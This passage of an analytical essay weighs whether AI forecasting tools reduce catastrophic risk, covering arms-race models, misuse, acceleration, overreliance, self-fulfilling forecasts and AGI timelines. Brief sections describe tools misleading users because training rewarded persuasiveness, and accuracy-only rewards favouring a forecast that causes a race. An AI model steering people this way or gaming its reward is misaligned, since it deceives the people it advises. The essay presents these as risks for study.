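Here k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is close to zero, the race is almost a coin toss. When it is very large, the higher score wins almost every time, as in the earlier model, and openness can again be more dangerous than secrecy.

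As luck becomes more important, a state gains less by cutting corners, so a close race becomes less dangerous. In one example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness becomes the safer option once m falls below about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.3 still wins 86% of the time, so openness can be safer even when the stronger side usually wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the cold war. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented this race. But the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them built after it learned that it was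 ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large, known lead calms a race.

The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, is their example of the opposite effect. The United States and the Soviet Union were close in the space race, and the launch made this obvious to everyone. The American government had not treated its own satellite programme as urgent, but it sped up and launched a satellite four months later. The researchers chose both cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test whether it is right.

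They also expect races to become more decisive as a technology nears completion, because states understand better what it will take to win. If so, publishing information about rivals would be safest early on. A forecast that powerful AI is close could also be risky, because a state that expects rapid progress is more likely to believe a small lead will decide the outcome.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by modelling two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages the states to race, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a disaster to be much worse than losing the race, and the worse the states believe it would be, the more reason they have to pause. If a good forecasting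 system showed that superintelligence was both near and dangerous, it might therefore give a government more reason to race and more reason to pause.

The case for openness is stronger if rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop AI development at any time, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed. If the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

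When that risk is low, the companies can't sustain a slower pace. When it is high enough, they can, even if they hide their new models for a long time. In between, each company goes slowly as long as the other appears to, and races if it discovers cheating. This works only if they discover cheating quickly. For example, if knowledge about safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a company that races in secret for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react.

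Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from promising to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators like those from METR. However, in this middle range, openness makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it, because both companies will still race if each expects the other to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, found that companies may also race until disaster strikes if they learn about each other's decisions too slowly or have too little confidence in each other's rationality.

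Real people may not behave like the players in any of these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. In exploratory analyses, people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind or when their opponent had chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. The experiment varied only how large the risk could become, so it doesn't show whether people would have been safer without knowing how their opponent was doing.

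The evidence that foresight could worsen a race is therefore mostly theoretical and concerns a fairly narrow kind of information, namely who is slightly ahead late in a race that a small lead could decide. An evaluator could withhold this and still be useful. For instance, METR could confirm that two companies were both keeping to an agreed pace without saying which had the better model.

### Who gets the best forecasts?

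Foresight could also help some people outmanoeuvre others. Forethought worries that the answers from its proposed tools might keep improving as users spend more on computing power. The rich could then buy the best foresight, use it to manipulate or outwit everyone else, and become even richer.

A small advantage could be enough for this. Someone who wins 52% of even bets has about a 62% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, but about 89% after 1,000. A bank or government that makes thousands of decisions a year could therefore gain a lot from slightly better forecasts.

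In response, Forethought proposes distributing the tools broadly, but it expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, because the tools may need large computing budgets and a lot of the user's time. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through better news articles or forecasts in search results. This is a weak form of broad distribution, because it depends on what those organisations choose to share, and some of them, such as hedge funds, would have a financial reason to keep the forecasts they pay for secret.

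High computing costs would be less of a problem for questions that many people share. Suppose a very good answer costs $10,000. A government could pay once to find out how likely AI is to help criminals attack hospitals, then publish the answer for millions to read. But if 10,000 local trade unions each wanted to know how AI would affect their own members, they would need $100 million in total. It therefore seems achievable to distribute general warnings widely, but much harder to do the same with private advice that gives people an advantage in negotiations.

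So far, spending more doesn't seem to have given anyone an overwhelming lead in short-term forecasting. General chatbots are only a few months behind the best specialised systems. This could change if companies can use vast amounts of computing power to automate the development of forecasting tools.

Access to good analysis is already very unequal. Intelligence agencies and large companies employ analysts, while most people rely on the news. Forethought thinks cheap tools could narrow this gap, and that people would be harder to manipulate if many of them had similar analyses. These tools might not have to be the best available. If a company says a new law would force it to leave the country, even a fairly basic tool could find that the company made the same threat five years ago and stayed.

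Forethought also worries that people would misuse the tools to scheme, including by planning crimes. Distributing the tools broadly doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because schemers would get them too. Developers could refuse to help with obviously harmful plans, but a plan to take over a company or a political party may look much like an ordinary strategy. Forethought accepts that somebody needs to work out how to prevent such misuse but doesn't claim to have a solution.

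Better information can even hurt the people who have it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which a defender is worse off with a well-informed AI adviser, because the attacker knows about the adviser and changes its behaviour. Suppose an adviser always announces when a bank's defences are strong. When it says nothing, criminals can infer that the defences are weak. The bank would be better off if the adviser could commit in advance to revealing nothing. The games prove that this can happen, but don't show how often it does.

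### Could work on foresight speed up dangerous AI?

Accurate forecasts have helped speed up a dangerous technology before. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the estimates were much more precise, and the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It then greatly increased its spending, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had cost 0.4% of GDP.

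AI forecasts might have a similar effect. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work could alarm a labour minister, but it could also convince an investor to buy more computers. The tools might also speed up AI development more directly, because an AI system that is good at planning and forecasting may be good at AI research too.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives different answers for different applications. Some tools, such as those for automated negotiation, have little to do with the central problems of AI development. They could bring advanced AI forward by attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but Forethought expects the overall effect to be very small.

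Other applications could speed up AI noticeably, for instance if automating one field of research helped to automate another. Forethought weighs this harm against the benefit of having the tool earlier. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tool would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but make advanced AI arrive a month sooner. If each month of lost preparation would raise that chance by 0.2 points, the tool would still be worth building, but not if it brought AI forward by more than two and a half months.

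Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and people who think extra time is very valuable will reject more tools. But the calculation shows that someone can worry about acceleration and still support some kinds of foresight work. Improving a forecasting system built on existing language models probably does less to advance AI than training a new model to be a better planner.

If companies would soon build a tool anyway, a charity that funds it first won't speed up AI by much, but won't do much good either. Forethought therefore suggests funding tools that the market neglects, or ones that would arrive just before people badly need them.

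The attention that forecasts draw to AI may be harder to control than the forecasting tools themselves. Confidence in a technology can attract enormous investment, as it did in the Manhattan Project and the American response to Sputnik. But in both cases governments were responding to evidence of what was possible, and AI companies already provide plenty of that by releasing their products. Another forecast probably adds little to investors' enthusiasm, unless it reveals something they did not know, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

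### Trusting the wrong tools

The harms described so far come mostly from accurate information, but people may also rely too much on tools that are wrong. Human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, so a government that had trusted either would have been badly prepared.

A good average record can hide this weakness. Suppose a tool answers 980 ordinary questions with a Brier score of 0.08, and 20 questions about AI with a score of 0.58, roughly what experts achieved on the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament. Its overall score would be 0.09, which still looks excellent, but a minister asking about AI needs to see the score for those 20 questions. Forethought therefore wants developers to track and publish where their tools do well and badly.

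Scenario tools could also mislead people because they use language models to play companies and governments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in a simplified AI race, and finds that the models follow more extreme policies. If this holds in realistic simulations, a minister might conclude that a rival is certain to race when its real leaders would hesitate.

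Worse, a tool could steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Forethought calls this epistemic misalignment and considers it one of the two biggest risks from rapid progress in such tools. It could happen if developers unintentionally reward a system for being persuasive. People could then make enormous mistakes on its advice, such as handing control of the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating ones that are.

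Forethought bases its argument for this risk on how AI training works, and gives no example of it happening. The lack of an example is only slightly reassuring, because the worry is that people wouldn't notice the problem. But the danger should be smaller for short-range forecasts, which people can check, than for moral and philosophical advice or forecasts about the distant future.

The other risk that Forethought ranks among the biggest is that people come to trust a bad tool and can't easily replace it. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use, so a mediocre system that arrived early could become the standard. Its owner would have a commercial reason to make it praise itself and criticise its rivals. People who relied on it for advice would then get biased answers about which tool to trust.

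Forethought is particularly concerned about tools that judge which claims are true. Building such a tool now takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. If AI could do most of this work, anyone with enough computing power could build a convincing imitation.

Waiting might not help, because some tool will become established first. Forethought points out that if the people most worried about this problem stay out of the market, they leave it to others. It recommends open systems that outsiders can audit, and development by organisations that don't profit from misleading people. Those organisations may lack the money to build the best tools, so Forethought suggests they could test and publicly rate other developers' tools. Trusted ratings might also make it easier for users to abandon a tool that became established too early.

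Forethought is somewhat worried that people who use even a reliable tool would gradually lose their ability to reason critically, which would also make them slower to notice if the tool went wrong. Like the entrenchment of bad tools, this is a plausible prediction that Forethought has not tested.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. If a trusted system gives a 60% chance that hackers will shut down a power company, the company may improve its security and prevent the attack. The forecast will then look wrong, even though it helped prevent the attack. A forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect. Suppose the chance of an attack is 60% minus half the published figure, because a higher figure leads to stronger precautions. The only accurate forecast is then 40%, since half of 40 is 20 and 60 − 20 = 40.

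A self-fulfilling forecast is more dangerous. For example, the United States and China might both trust the same forecasting system, and each might race only if it expects the other to. If the system predicts a 90% chance of a race, both governments prepare for one, and the chance becomes 90%. If it predicts 10%, both hold back, and the chance becomes 10%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so scoring the system on accuracy does not favour the forecast that makes a race less likely.

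Rewarding accuracy could even favour the race. If predicting a race made it 99% certain to happen, the expected Brier score would fall to about 0.01. A developer who rewarded the system only for accuracy would then unintentionally reward it for causing the more predictable outcome.

This example is hypothetical. Forethought only briefly mentions forecasts that affect their own outcomes. It thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before the problem became serious, and that this leaves plenty of time to work on it. That seems right for most subjects, since the intelligence agencies that ran their own prediction market hardly used it. The problem could arise sooner where a few people make the decisions, because only the leaders of two companies or governments would need to trust the forecast.

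A forecaster could reduce the danger by publishing conditional forecasts. In the example, it could report that a race is 90% likely if each government expects the other to race, and 10% likely if each can check that the other is holding back. Both governments would then know that the outcome depended on whether they could verify each other's restraint.

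## How does foresight compare with other ways of reducing the risk?

Even if better foresight would do more good than harm, the people who work on it could work on other ways of reducing the risk instead. The main alternatives are alignment research, regulation and slowing down AI development.

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Regulation means rules that a government enforces on people who build or use AI, such as compulsory safety tests or liability for damage. Slowing down means deliberately delaying more powerful AI through a company's own decision, a law or a treaty. The categories overlap, because a law can order a pause and a pause can give alignment researchers more time.

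### If only one approach worked

Suppose that three of the four approaches failed completely. The fourth would still achieve something, but not the same thing in each case.

| The only success | What people would gain | What would still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | AI systems would do what their owners wanted, provided the owners used the new methods | Owners could use obedient AI to seize power, and companies could keep replacing workers until nobody needed them |
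| Regulation | A government could keep untested systems off the market | Nobody would know how to make those systems safe, and other countries could still build them |
| Slowing down | People would have more years before the danger arrived | The danger would be just as great when the delay ended |
| Foresight | People would see trouble coming and could take simple precautions, such as protecting hospitals' computers | They could not fix the AI, restrain its makers or buy time |

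Foresight does badly here because it works mostly by improving the other three. In the earlier worked example, neither the safety test nor the liability law did any good alone. Forethought divides the work of getting through a dangerous period into identifying the challenges, coordinating on a response and carrying it out. Foresight is mainly about the first.

Society can pursue several approaches at once, so the useful comparison is between small additions to each. For example, alignment researchers might spend five years making one kind of AI safe, while companies stop using that kind after two years. A forecast that helped researchers anticipate the change could then be more useful than another alignment project.

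### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare charitable causes often look at scale (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already gets). The table uses invented figures to show how these combine.

| | Alignment research | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by solving the whole problem | 10 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
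| Share of the problem solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 10% |
| Spending now | $100 million | $10 million |
| Risk removed by the next $1 million | 0.005 points | 0.02 points |

The next million would increase spending on alignment by 1% and spending on foresight by 10%. It would therefore do four times as much good in foresight, even though alignment is the bigger problem. But if doubling the spending on foresight solved only 1% of the problem, the last figure would fall to 0.002 and the million would do more good in alignment.

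Nobody has real figures for this table, but people have views about each row. If AI systems with the wrong goals are the main danger, alignment research probably has the largest scale. Finnveden guesses that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve his probability of an AI takeover. That would put foresight close behind, but only if people believed the evidence.

Forethought argues that speeding up helpful AI tools is easier than slowing down dangerous ones. Anyone can start building a tool, but a slowdown needs the agreement of companies that expect to profit from going faster, and if one developer stops, another may take its place. Trying to delay a technology also creates conflict with people who want it. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, makes much the same case but adds that people can do both at once.

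I think this comparison is too favourable to foresight, because people can build a forecasting tool without a minister's permission but can't make the minister use it. American intelligence agencies, for example, hardly used the prediction market they already had. Slowing AI development also looks less hopeless than it did when Forethought was writing in March 2025, because OpenAI has since paused some of its training and shelved a model.

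Forethought also thinks that building AI tools will often achieve more than doing technical safety research directly, because the builders can help direct far more mental work than they could do themselves. It thinks many people in politics compete for a few important ways to influence outcomes, whereas hundreds of people could each build a different tool. These judgements are plausible, but they come from people who favour the work, and Forethought offers no measurements to support them.

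Foresight probably compares best on neglectedness. In 2025, Qureshi knew of only a handful of projects building AI tools for better decisions, and contrasted them with the billions going into general AI agents. That contrast overstates foresight's neglectedness a little, because a donor who wants to reduce AI risk would be choosing between foresight and alignment or regulation, not between foresight and agents.

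### Broad and targeted attempts

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, distinguished targeted from broad attempts to influence the distant future. Targeted attempts deal with a specific challenge that could decide how things go, while broad attempts improve humanity's ability to deal with whatever challenges arise.

One argument for broad attempts is that people in the past could not have chosen good targets. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an EA Forum article, quotes Beckstead's example of someone who reads about a telephone in a novel in 1500. Trying to design one would have been a waste of time. He would have done better to teach or defend science against its enemies, so that later generations could invent the telephone. The writer Brian Tomasik similarly suggests that an altruist in 1800 would have guessed wrong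 about which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have been right to promote peace and wisdom.

These examples depend on the target being far away. By 1875, a year before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, drafting designs for one was an excellent use of time. AI companies already exist, and some of their systems have broken into other people's computers, so someone worried about AI today may be closer to the position of a telephone designer in 1875 than one in 1500.

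Toby Ord similarly replies that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century, so targeted work can achieve much more than it could in 1800. He adds that broad efforts already receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

Foresight can be broad or targeted. The EA Forum article distinguishes the number of ways an intervention could help from the number of steps each way takes. Bednets protect people from malaria in one way that takes a few steps, while promoting peace could reduce existential risk in many ways that each take many steps. Singapore's foresight unit is like promoting peace, since it might help with a pandemic, a war or an ageing population. A forecast of AI-assisted attacks on power companies has a single purpose, but it still takes many steps to help, because people have to read it, believe it, pass a law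 and enforce it.

Advocates of foresight can't claim that it is both broadly useful and neglected. Work meant to help with every future problem adds to the enormous sums that society already spends on schools, universities and newspapers. Work focused on AI is much more neglected, but it loses most of its value if AI turns out not to be the problem.

Philosophers have not settled which kind of work deserves priority. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney consider whether there are many ways to improve the far future or only a few, but reach no firm conclusion.

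### Does foresight help in almost any scenario?

Many advocates think foresight is likely to help whichever risks arise. A government may not know whether its worst problem will be a rogue AI, a coup or mass unemployment, but early warning would help with any of them. Todd expects slightly better judgement to be valuable in almost any future. Qureshi's rule of thumb is that helping people understand the world and coordinate is usually good for humanity, provided most people mean well.

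In *Cluelessness*, Greaves raises a problem for claims like these. People can't foresee most consequences of any action, and those consequences may matter more than the ones they can foresee. She distinguishes two versions of the problem, only one of which is serious.

If someone stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them delay other people by a few seconds. This changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and a murderous dictator might descend from one of those children. Such effects don't fade with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, their total will on average be about 80 units from zero. But there is no more reason to expect a dictator if the person helps than if they walk on, so the unforeseeable effects don't change which choice has the better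 expected result. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks people can safely ignore it.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect better long-run effects from one option, different reasons to expect better effects from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not mirror images of each other, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

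Greaves doesn't discuss foresight, but it seems to fit her description. Better information about AI could help governments prepare, but it could also let two bitter rivals learn that they are almost level, give rich organisations another advantage, or attract more investment in AI.

Suppose, using invented figures, a foresight programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if it works and raises it by 2 points if it backfires. The programme is worth having only if the chance of backfiring is less than one in three. If the evidence is consistent with any chance of backfiring from 20% to 50%, the expected effect could be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.5 points.

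Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should consider the whole range of probabilities instead of picking one. Under a permissive rule, they may either fund the programme or not, because neither choice is better across the whole range. Under a strict rule, neither choice is allowed, because each is worse somewhere in the range. This doesn't help a donor, who has to do one or the other. Greaves is tentative about this, and accepts that the right response may be to settle on one probability and act on it.

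I think cluelessness seriously weakens the claim that foresight is a safe bet, but it gives little reason to prefer the alternatives, which have the same problem. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) argues that attempts to reduce existential risks are especially prone to backfire. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could weaken a country's ability to retaliate and so make a first strike more tempting. A safety-conscious company that tries to stay ahead of reckless competitors could bring dangerous AI forward. Friederich finds it surprisingly hard to think of "no regrets" actions, which is what the report on the Ottawa workshop called many of its proposals. Even drawing attention to neglected dangers, which is much of what a foresight unit does, can give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

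Friederich is more optimistic about side effects that are regular enough to study. The charity evaluator GiveWell investigated whether bednets would make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distort local markets or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits. Researchers could similarly study whether companies that receive AI forecasts spend more on safety or just buy more computers. They could not study effects on the next century this way, so advocates can better support the claim that foresight will help over the next few years than claims about the next century.

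### What is a 1% improvement worth?

Foresight could be worth paying for even if it never prevented a disaster directly, because it might make all the other work on AI risk slightly more effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $1 billion a year on that work. Better foresight that made it 1% more effective would be worth as much as another $10 million a year, while a 0.1% improvement would be worth only $1 million.

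Whether that is a good deal depends on what the foresight costs. The table assumes a programme that costs $4 million a year.

| Effect on the other work | Value per year | Value after paying for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more effective | $10 million | $6 million |
| 0.4% more effective | $4 million | Nothing |
| 0.1% more effective | $1 million | A loss of $3 million |
| 0.5% less effective | A loss of $5 million | A loss of $9 million |

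The last row is possible because forecasts can mislead the people who use them, as the 2022 forecasts of AI progress could have done.

The whole argument depends on the percentage improvement from foresight, which nobody has measured. Foresight could achieve a 1% improvement by moving $20 million a year from projects half as effective as the average to average ones. That sounds achievable if one or two large funders change their minds. A 0.1% improvement would require moving only $2 million, and sounds just as plausible. The programme would be a bargain at 1% but a waste of money at 0.1%, and we can't tell by intuition which figure is more likely.

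The percentage would be difficult to measure. A funder could obtain forecasts for a random half of its grant applications to test whether they changed its decisions. It couldn't test whether the decisions were better, because nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

Many other things, including better managers and faster computers, might also make work on AI risk 1% more effective, so the argument isn't specific to foresight. The first $4 million would probably pay for the most useful forecasts, so a second $4 million would add less.

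Foresight might also influence the much larger sums that AI companies spend. But they spend most of that money on making AI more capable, so making their spending 1% more effective could mean that dangerous AI arrives sooner.

### Does forecasting AI distract people from making it safe?

The Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probability estimates about advanced AI. In the online debate that followed, a critic objected that even perfect predictions about advanced AI would not by themselves make it less dangerous, and that the prize might do harm by drawing researchers away from alignment. The critic also doubted that forecasts of when AI will arrive do much to help people choose between alignment methods, since the most important question is whether a method could work at all.

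The critic drew on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a system helps only in proportion to how much the system uses that part. For example, if researchers spend 5% of their time choosing what to work on, a tool that makes choosing twice as fast saves them only 2.5% of their time. The analogy has a weakness, because a bad choice of project can waste the other 95%.

Other people in the debate defended forecasting. If the Future Fund learned that AI was much more dangerous than it had thought, it might move almost all its money to AI, a huge change for the cost of a prize. One forecaster said that estimates of the risk of nuclear war had already affected some people's decisions.

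The two sides disagreed mostly about how much was left to decide. Another forecast could help a foundation that is still choosing between causes a lot, but it does little for someone who is already sure that AI is the top priority and knows which research to do. The critic soon conceded that the details of a particular case would usually matter more than these general arguments.

That seems right to me, and it is a reason not to pay for many more estimates of the long-term risk, which months of argument between experts and superforecasters barely changed. It is a much weaker reason not to pay for forecasts that would settle a particular decision, such as whether to fund research on a kind of AI that companies may soon abandon.

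### Will companies build the tools anyway?

Qureshi accepts that companies may build many of these tools without help from people trying to do good. Start-ups now sell forecasts to hedge funds, which strengthens this objection.

Forethought describes several ways a charity's efforts could be wasted. If the charity spends $5 million on a tool, for example, companies might respond by spending $4 million less on similar ones. Once AI can do most of the programming, somebody may be able to build the same tool for almost nothing. New methods could also make the tool useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

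Forethought replies that companies might take a year or two to adjust, and that even a short head start could matter if it came at a critical time. Qureshi adds that an early project may attract investment or produce knowledge that speeds up later ones, as with COVID-19 vaccines. The mRNA technology behind some of them had worked since the mid-2000s, but the vaccines did not arrive until late 2020. The example only partly supports the point, because nobody could have made the vaccines before the virus existed, though earlier investment could have provided more factories and experience. Ministers who had already practised using a forecasting tool might similarly be quicker to use it in a crisis.

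The more convincing reply is that the market underfunds some valuable work. A hedge fund will pay for a forecast of share prices because it can keep the profits. A public warning that saves a million people $10 each is worth $10 million, but none of them would pay much for it, and they don't have to pay once it is public. Qureshi expects companies to neglect tools for ethical reasoning and for forecasts with no obvious commercial use. Companies also have little reason to pay for independent tests that might make their products look bad.

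Forethought also suggests collecting good data, which should remain useful when today's models are obsolete.

The objection that companies will do the work anyway also applies to some alignment research, since companies want to sell AI that does what their customers ask. It hardly applies to slowing AI development, which the market discourages. So a donor who mainly wants to fund what companies won't do has some reason to prefer slowing development to improving foresight, if a slowdown is realistically achievable.

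### How many people should work on it?

In March 2025, Forethought suggested that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should focus on speeding up helpful AI applications, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. Six months later, Qureshi suggested that a few hundred people should work on AI tools for better decisions, and warned that this was "not a mature area".

These figures cover different kinds of work. Forethought's 30% includes people working on forecasting and negotiation tools, but also those using AI to automate alignment research, improve computer security or detect new diseases. Qureshi's few hundred covers only people working on tools that help others understand the world or coordinate. If, hypothetically, 3,000 people worked on existential risk, Forethought's share would be 900. If a third of those 900 worked on the tools Qureshi has in mind, that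 would be 300 people, about the number Qureshi recommends.

Even so, Qureshi says that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic about many more people working in the area, and that 80,000 Hours may be underrating it. The difference seems to come partly from Forethought's expectation that AI systems will do more and more of the important work, which would make helping to direct them more valuable and give people who join early an advantage. Qureshi focuses on what a reader could do now, when there are few jobs, it is unclear which projects would help, and some could do harm. Many people would have to start their own organisation, which suits only some of them.

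80,000 Hours reflects this caution by listing AI-enhanced decision making among its "emerging priorities" and power-seeking AI among its "core problems". Qureshi's article draws extensively on Forethought's, so the two recommendations are not independent.

Neither organisation based its figure on evidence about results. Given how little anyone has measured, I find Qureshi's figure easier to defend. If the first few hundred people find useful things to do, others can follow them. Moving 30% of the field would take many people away from work on alignment and policy before anyone knew whether the new tools changed any decisions.

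## Would it come too late?

Starting with a few hundred people and adding more if they succeed makes sense only if there is time to wait for results. A sceptic can accept that foresight would reduce the risk and still object that it will come too late. A forecast helps only once somebody trusts it enough to act on it, and building institutions, track records and trust takes years. If the most important decisions about AI come sooner than that, the same money would do more good if spent on something that works faster.

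### When might the decisions come?

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will gain particular capabilities, not when decisions must be made. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz distinguishes the dates of these capabilities from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Foresight has to be in use before that point, which could come earlier or later than any particular milestone.

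Some of the earliest forecast dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. For much of 2026 it forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. The group brought its forecasts forward only slightly in August.

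In November the group changed its forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. That is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

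Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

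Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast within five days of METR's report, which is to their credit. But the new dates rely heavily on evidence about one company, Anthropic, and much of that evidence is unpublished. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these also use Anthropic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

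Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam is much more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI at work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published enough detail, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

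Other forecasters expect to wait longer. In late July 2026, the forecast on the platform Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which also has to show some skill at robotics. In spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

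Those two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was only 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The panel's AGI is also quite similar to the AI that Lifland and colleagues think might arrive before 2028, so different definitions explain little of the gap of more than twenty years.

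None of these dates is very stable. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, nearly all the forecasters who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert, finds none of them especially reliable, and concludes that they neither establish that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

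### A two-year programme and an eight-year programme

Suppose two foresight programmes start in December 2026. One takes two years to build an AI forecasting service and persuade a single ministry to use it. The other takes eight years to found a new public body and earn it the trust of several governments. The table shows how early or late each would be if the milestone arrived on its forecast date.

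| Milestone and forecast | Date | Two-year programme (ready December 2028) | Eight-year programme (ready December 2034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues, November) | 2027 | 1 to 2 years late | 7 to 8 years late |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April) | Mid-2028 | 6 months late | 6½ years late |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, July) | August 2028 | 4 months late | Over 6 years late |
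| Automated coder (Lifland, April) | Mid-2030 | 18 months early | 4½ years late |
| First general AI system (Metaculus, July) | October 2032 | Almost 4 years early | 2 years late |
| AGI (expert panel, spring) | 2050 | Over 21 years early | Over 15 years early |

The eight-year programme would finish in time only on the panel's forecast, and the panel answered months before METR published its report. The two-year programme would finish in time on half of the forecasts, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have both since moved their forecasts earlier.

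A median does not show how uncertain each forecaster is. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. On those figures, the eight-year programme had about a 20% chance of finishing before an automated coder arrived, and the two-year programme had at least a 40% chance.

A programme that will probably be late may still be worth funding if it would do enough good when it is ready in time. The eight-year programme has a 20% chance of being ready in time, against 40% for the two-year one, so it would have to do twice as much good when it is in time to justify the same cost. That is possible, since a body that several governments trust could achieve much more than a service for one ministry. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it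 fails when the crucial events come later.

The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. If companies agreed to slow down by two years, the two-year programme would be in time for a superhuman AI researcher that would otherwise have arrived in 2027. Someone who expects very short timelines therefore has a reason to prioritise a slowdown, then use the extra time for foresight.

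### What a year's delay costs

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Suppose a government commissions a year-long study when the best AI can do tasks that take a person 16 hours. By the time ministers read the study, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

How much the delay matters depends heavily on the doubling time. With Lifland's April estimate of 4.5 months, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about sixfold in a year. At seven months, the long-run average, it would grow by a factor of about 3.3, and the study would appear when AI could do 52-hour tasks. An eightfold increase in task length could easily make a correct description of what criminals can do with AI wrong, even though it doesn't make AI eight times as dangerous.

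Some kinds of foresight stay useful longer than others. A list of what current models can do is soon out of date, but a law requiring companies to report the abilities of their best unreleased model each month covers whatever model they have at the time. A programme that takes years should therefore build ways of getting new information and leave describing current AI to faster projects.

### The Collingridge dilemma

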